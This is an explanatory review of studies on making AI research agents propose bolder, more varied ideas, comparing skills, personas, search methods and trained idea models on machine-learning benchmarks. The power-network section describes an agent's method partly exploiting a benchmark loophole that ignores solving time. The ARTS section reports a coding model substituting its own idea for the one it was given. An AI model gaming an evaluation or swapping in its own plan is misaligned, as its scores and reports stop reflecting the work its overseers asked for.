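Three problems recurred in the logs. Agents mistook standard practice for creativity. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated a common way of lowering the learning rate during training as a breakthrough. Agents also left processors idle. Finally, they started with varied ideas but narrowed quickly. An agent might find in the first hour that one small change to the model helped, then spend the remaining time tuning around it.

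### A persona that despises tuning

Zhong and colleagues wrote three instruction documents, called skills, to counter these habits.

At the start of a run, the research skill tells the agent to act as a "crazy research scientist" who disdains hyperparameter tuning and wants only breakthroughs. Before the agent works on the code, four helper agents review the literature on the scientific problem and on machine learning methods. The agent then sorts its ideas into bold and safe ones and checks whether the bold ones would surprise an expert in the field. If a bold idea turns out to be just tuning, the agent has to replace it.

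The experiment skill gives bold ideas first use of the processors and requires every processor to stay busy. After a failed run, the agent must decide whether to fix the code, try another implementation or drop the idea, and it may drop the idea only if it can explain why the idea cannot work. This rule targets the early retreat that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

The third skill is a checklist that interrupts the agent every hour. Its questions include whether the agent has quietly given up on its bold ideas and whether it is "just tweaking hyperparameters".

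| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain without skills | 10.4% | 4.4% |
| Average gain with skills | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| Median gain without skills | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Median gain with skills | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Benchmarks where the skills helped | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The medians, calculated from the published results, rose much less than the averages. Five benchmarks account for two-thirds of the increase for Opus, and one benchmark of Mars images accounts for almost half of the increase for Codex. If the skills had no average effect on Codex, a difference this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

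The evidence for Opus is stronger because, on six of the benchmarks, its single run with skills beat all four of its runs without them.

### The case where the idea changed

The best example of a change in the idea itself comes from a benchmark on electricity networks. A model predicts the voltages across a network and is scored on how badly they violate the physical rule that power flowing into each point must equal power flowing out.

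Without the skills, Opus mainly trained the model to copy known correct answers and added the physical rule as a secondary goal. This reduced the error by 64.4%. With the skills, Opus made the rule the main training goal because it can test a prediction without a known answer. Opus also used the model's prediction as a first guess and adjusted the voltages until they nearly satisfied the equations. This approach reduced the error by 91.0%.

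Opus found a useful reformulation of the training goal in two of its four runs without the skills, so the skills may have helped it develop an idea it sometimes had anyway. The same skills made Codex's result on this benchmark worse, from a 4.6% gain to a 12.8% loss.

The benchmark also has a loophole, because a conventional equation solver gives the exact answer on small networks and the benchmark does not count solving time. Adjusting the voltages after the model's prediction goes part of the way toward using such a solver. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a harder version with a much larger network and a penalty for slow answers, and gave both agents the skills and three days to work on it.

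Codex reduced the error by 99.5% on the harder version. It used the model's prediction as a starting point for a solver and allowed up to four solver steps, with more for difficult cases. Opus reduced the error by 88%, but spent the last 60 hours mostly adjusting learning rates.

Extra time did not help on forest carbon. In its 12-hour run with skills, Opus had reduced the error by 35.3% by forecasting all the years at once. Neither agent found this idea in three days. Codex combined dozens of models and did 37% better on the validation data, but the single model it had left for the final test did 25% worse than the published one.

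Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains on most of the benchmarks remained marginal and driven by engineering. They also report that the skills led to ideas that were more varied and closer to the scientific problem. However, they compare ideas using timelines from the five benchmarks where Opus gained most with the skills, and the study includes no independent ratings of novelty or importance.

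The researchers tested the three skills only together. Keeping eight processors busy could raise scores even if the ideas were no bolder, and the literature review could raise them even without the persona. The researchers also designed the skills after studying failures on these same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

### Why a request for novelty may not be enough

Requests for novelty had little visible effect in the earlier studies of AI ideas. Tang and Yang asked for novel ideas in their prompts, but the systems mostly proposed new methods for existing questions. It is hard to tell whether the request had a small effect or none without a version of each prompt that omits it.

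Asking for boldness can make ideas more alike. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), an agent that repeatedly revised product ideas to make them bolder greatly reduced their diversity. Perhaps the model revised every idea toward the same stock type of bold product. The most varied ideas came from people working without AI, followed by people who chose the problem and left the solution to the AI. These were product ideas, so the result may not apply to research.

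Using several different personas seems to work better than making one persona bolder. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), ideas became more diverse with more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas. More varied critics also made the final proposals more feasible. Only GPT-4 judged quality, so the gain in variety is better established than any gain in quality.

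Unlike a simple request for novelty, the AGENT4SCI skills name the behavior to avoid, such as changing the learning rate, which an agent can recognize more easily than it can judge whether an idea is new. The skills also give bold ideas computing time and keep them from being dropped after a failed run. The hourly checklist repeats the message when the agent is most likely to have narrowed its search.

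But the two kinds of study also measure different things. Zhong and colleagues kept the question fixed and measured the score, while Tang and Yang measured whether the question was new, so an agent could double its gains with the skills without ever proposing a new question.

### Less variety, fewer medals

Varied ideas can raise scores even if none of them is original. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and several universities examined 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

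Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety by the types of model an agent planned to train in its first five ideas. They used Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if every idea uses the same type and 2 bits if the ideas are spread evenly over four types. Agents with more variety won more medals. This could be because stronger language models are both more varied and better at programming, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

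To encourage variety, the researchers showed their standard agents the agents' earlier ideas and told them to make some ideas simple and others complex, and to try something different each time. For comparison, they replaced both instructions with one to propose ideas similar to the earlier ones. The share of tasks where the first five ideas used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%.

They tested both versions with two selection rules. The greedy rule always builds on the program with the best score so far. Monte Carlo tree search also gives some weight to programs the agent has rarely explored. On 22 competitions, the less varied ideas lowered the share of attempts that won a medal by 6.9 percentage points under the greedy rule and 8.4 points under tree search.

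About half of the drop came from two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The less varied agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The standard agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Variety therefore helped largely by protecting agents against programming failures, a benefit that may shrink as agents get better at coding.

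In the experiment, pushing agents toward similar ideas lowered their scores. This doesn't show that pushing them beyond their usual variety would help, and the experiment didn't measure whether any idea was new or important.

### Choosing ideas by more than their scores

A low score can mean that an idea is bad or that the agent implemented it badly. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, argue that most search methods don't distinguish between these cases, so a polished version of a modest idea scores higher than a rough version of a promising one.

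In the ARTS system, one model acts as the scientist and another writes the code. The scientist can read the code and logs of every earlier experiment and choose which one to build on, whatever its score. In the researchers' illustration, the scientist chooses an experiment that scored 0.10 because the logs show that its model needed more training, and the next version scores 0.55.

The scientist then lists several ideas with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random. ARTS borrows this step from *Verbalized Sampling*. Without it, the scientist tended to return small changes to the learning rate, and when it chose from its own list, it tended to pick the first idea. Later in the search, the scientist is instructed to list less likely ideas. The coding model must also implement the idea as given, because it otherwise substituted its own.

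ARTS had the best average result on 16 of 22 machine learning tasks, and its mean normalized score was 15.3% higher than that of the leading earlier methods. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of random sampling from the effect of reading the logs.

Juneja and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as the scientist during the search. The reward is 1 if an experiment scores in the top 30% so far, 0 if it scores lower but at least matches the starting program, −0.2 if it scores below the starting program, and −0.5 if it produces no score.

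This reward can favor small steps. A tweak that reaches the top 30% one time in three and otherwise at least matches the starting program would average a reward of about 0.33. A bold idea that reaches the top 30% one time in five and otherwise produces no score would average 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, no matter how large its successes are.

The trained model still returned to a difficult idea on at least one task, navigating a maze. It kept refining a model with a memory of earlier steps, an approach that other methods had dropped after unstable early results. People had already found this solution, and it was their best, so the result is evidence of persistence more than originality. The researchers report that sampling kept the ideas diverse during training.

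In *AutoScientists*, by Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), agents choose experiments without a central planner. They read a shared record of results, form teams around hypotheses they find promising, and criticize each proposal before using computing time on it. They also share their failures so that other teams don't repeat them.

AutoScientists reached a target score for training a small language model 1.9 times as fast as Karpathy's autoresearch, given the same experiment budget. When both systems started from an already improved program, AutoScientists found seven more improvements and autoresearch found none. AutoScientists also developed a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations that beat the previous best by 6.5% across 217 datasets. It scored higher and got past a plateau, but these results don't show whether its ideas were more varied or original.

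### One researcher's taste

An agent can't learn from a score which questions are worth asking, so some developers give it direction from another source. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, 2026) did this in a project on simulated four-legged robots that have to cross a room full of obstacles. An earlier system modeled on autoresearch had drifted into refining its current best program.

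The new system includes kkanbu, a database of one researcher's views, values and ways of reasoning. Agents consult it when they decide what to read, which experiment to run, what to look for in the results and which question to pursue next. Before each experiment, they record a prediction and the result that would refute it, and they can't change either afterward.

Zhang and colleagues ran 11 lines of research with kkanbu and the same 11 without it. Both versions refuted about three-quarters of their own hypotheses. The best trained controller came from the version without kkanbu and scored 91.0 out of 100, compared with 88.5 for the best one with kkanbu. The version with kkanbu achieved the highest score overall, 92.4, by adding a filter that corrects the robot's movements when a collision is likely. But the researchers chose the filter's setting from five options using the same test conditions,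 which may have inflated that score.

The taste record had a clearer effect on which areas the agents explored. Five of the 45 experiments with kkanbu tried to improve a controller's behavior after training, compared with none of the 34 without it. By chance alone, all five would have fallen in the kkanbu group about 5% of the time. The record lists this area as one of four to explore, so the agents were partly following a suggestion.

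Kkanbu also carried lessons between lines of research. Without it, seven lines separately discovered that the expert demonstrations never showed the robot stepping sideways. One line then produced new demonstrations with sideways steps and braking, which led to the best trained controller. So agents without the taste record could still question the data instead of only making small adjustments to the model.

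A different researcher ran each version, which could explain the differences. The version without kkanbu also had some of the researcher's taste built into its scoring and required predictions. The record seems to have broadened the search without raising scores. Hypotheses made with it were correct no more often than those made without it. Zhang and colleagues did not have outside experts judge whether the questions became more important.

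### A list of problems to solve

Pro² Agent, from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, supplies direction through an explicit list of problems. Before it builds anything, the agent examines the data and computing limits, lists what might be holding performance back, and searches the literature for solutions. Each solution gets a belief score, b, between 0 and 1. The agent then tests the solution with the highest priority:

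priority = b / (N + 1)

where N is the number of times the agent has already worked on that problem. A solution with a belief score of 0.9 has a priority of 0.3 if the agent has tried the problem twice. A less promising solution to an untouched problem, with a belief score of 0.5, would therefore go first.

If a test reaches its target improvement, the agent keeps the change and raises the belief score. Otherwise it removes the change and lowers the score. The agent starts tuning only after this phase, and it may not change the model's design or data while tuning.

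Chen and colleagues tested simpler versions on the same 22 competitions that the Meta team used, with 24 hours for each attempt.

| Version | First solution won a medal | Best solution won a medal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps track only of code | 10.6% | 56.1% |
| Lists problems without supporting evidence | 47.0% | 77.3% |
| Lists problems with evidence but never updates the list | 56.1% | 83.3% |
| Full system | 57.6% | 89.4% |

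The list itself accounts for most of the improvement. In one competition, the agent had to convert images of molecules into text. It first suspected that shrinking the images erased details of the chemical bonds, and a test with sharper images reduced the errors. It then turned to the grammar of the chemical text and won a bronze medal. None of the earlier systems the researchers examined had won a medal on this task.

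With its problem list, Pro² Agent finds more known techniques, though not necessarily new ones. On the five hardest competitions, the full system used more techniques from past winning entries than a version without the list. Pro² Agent also does better at reaching a good standard than an exceptional one. Across all 75 competitions, it won medals in 76.0% with a 48-hour limit, while an earlier system, MARS+, won medals in 62.7% with 24 hours and two faster processors. But MARS+ won gold in 33.8%, compared with 25.3% for Pro² Agent.

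The priority rule could also discourage persistence. After four attempts at a problem, even a solution with an unchanged belief score of 0.9 has a priority of only 0.18. A crash lowers the belief score just as failing a fair test does, although the cause may be only a programming error. ARTS and the AGENT4SCI skills handle this better because they have the agent find out why an experiment failed before it judges the idea.

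### Training a model to propose better ideas

Developers can also train a model to propose ideas. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model suggests ideas and another writes the code. With a small Qwen3-8B model as the coder, the average score was 25.4 without a separate idea model, 28.0 with ideas from Claude Sonnet 3.5, and 29.8 with ideas from a Qwen3-8B trained to propose them.

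Training shifted the ideas from hyperparameter tuning toward data preparation and feature design, which worked more often. This raised scores, but the new ideas were still routine engineering.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) targets creativity more directly. Its model, NIGHT-8B, scored higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B on measures of citation and originality in all 36 fields tested. Its proposals also covered a wider range of research approaches, about 1.4 more categories out of seven. Part of this increase came from randomly changing the model's actions early in training, which exposed it to less familiar behavior. The range of contribution types, such as methods or datasets, widened much less, from 0.370 to 0.425 on a scale where 1 is an even spread.

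Of these remedies, citation measures come closest to measuring importance, but training on them is risky. Tang and Yang's citation estimates poorly predicted how often papers were cited. A model rewarded for high estimates could raise its score by moving toward topics that are already popular, whether or not its questions mattered.
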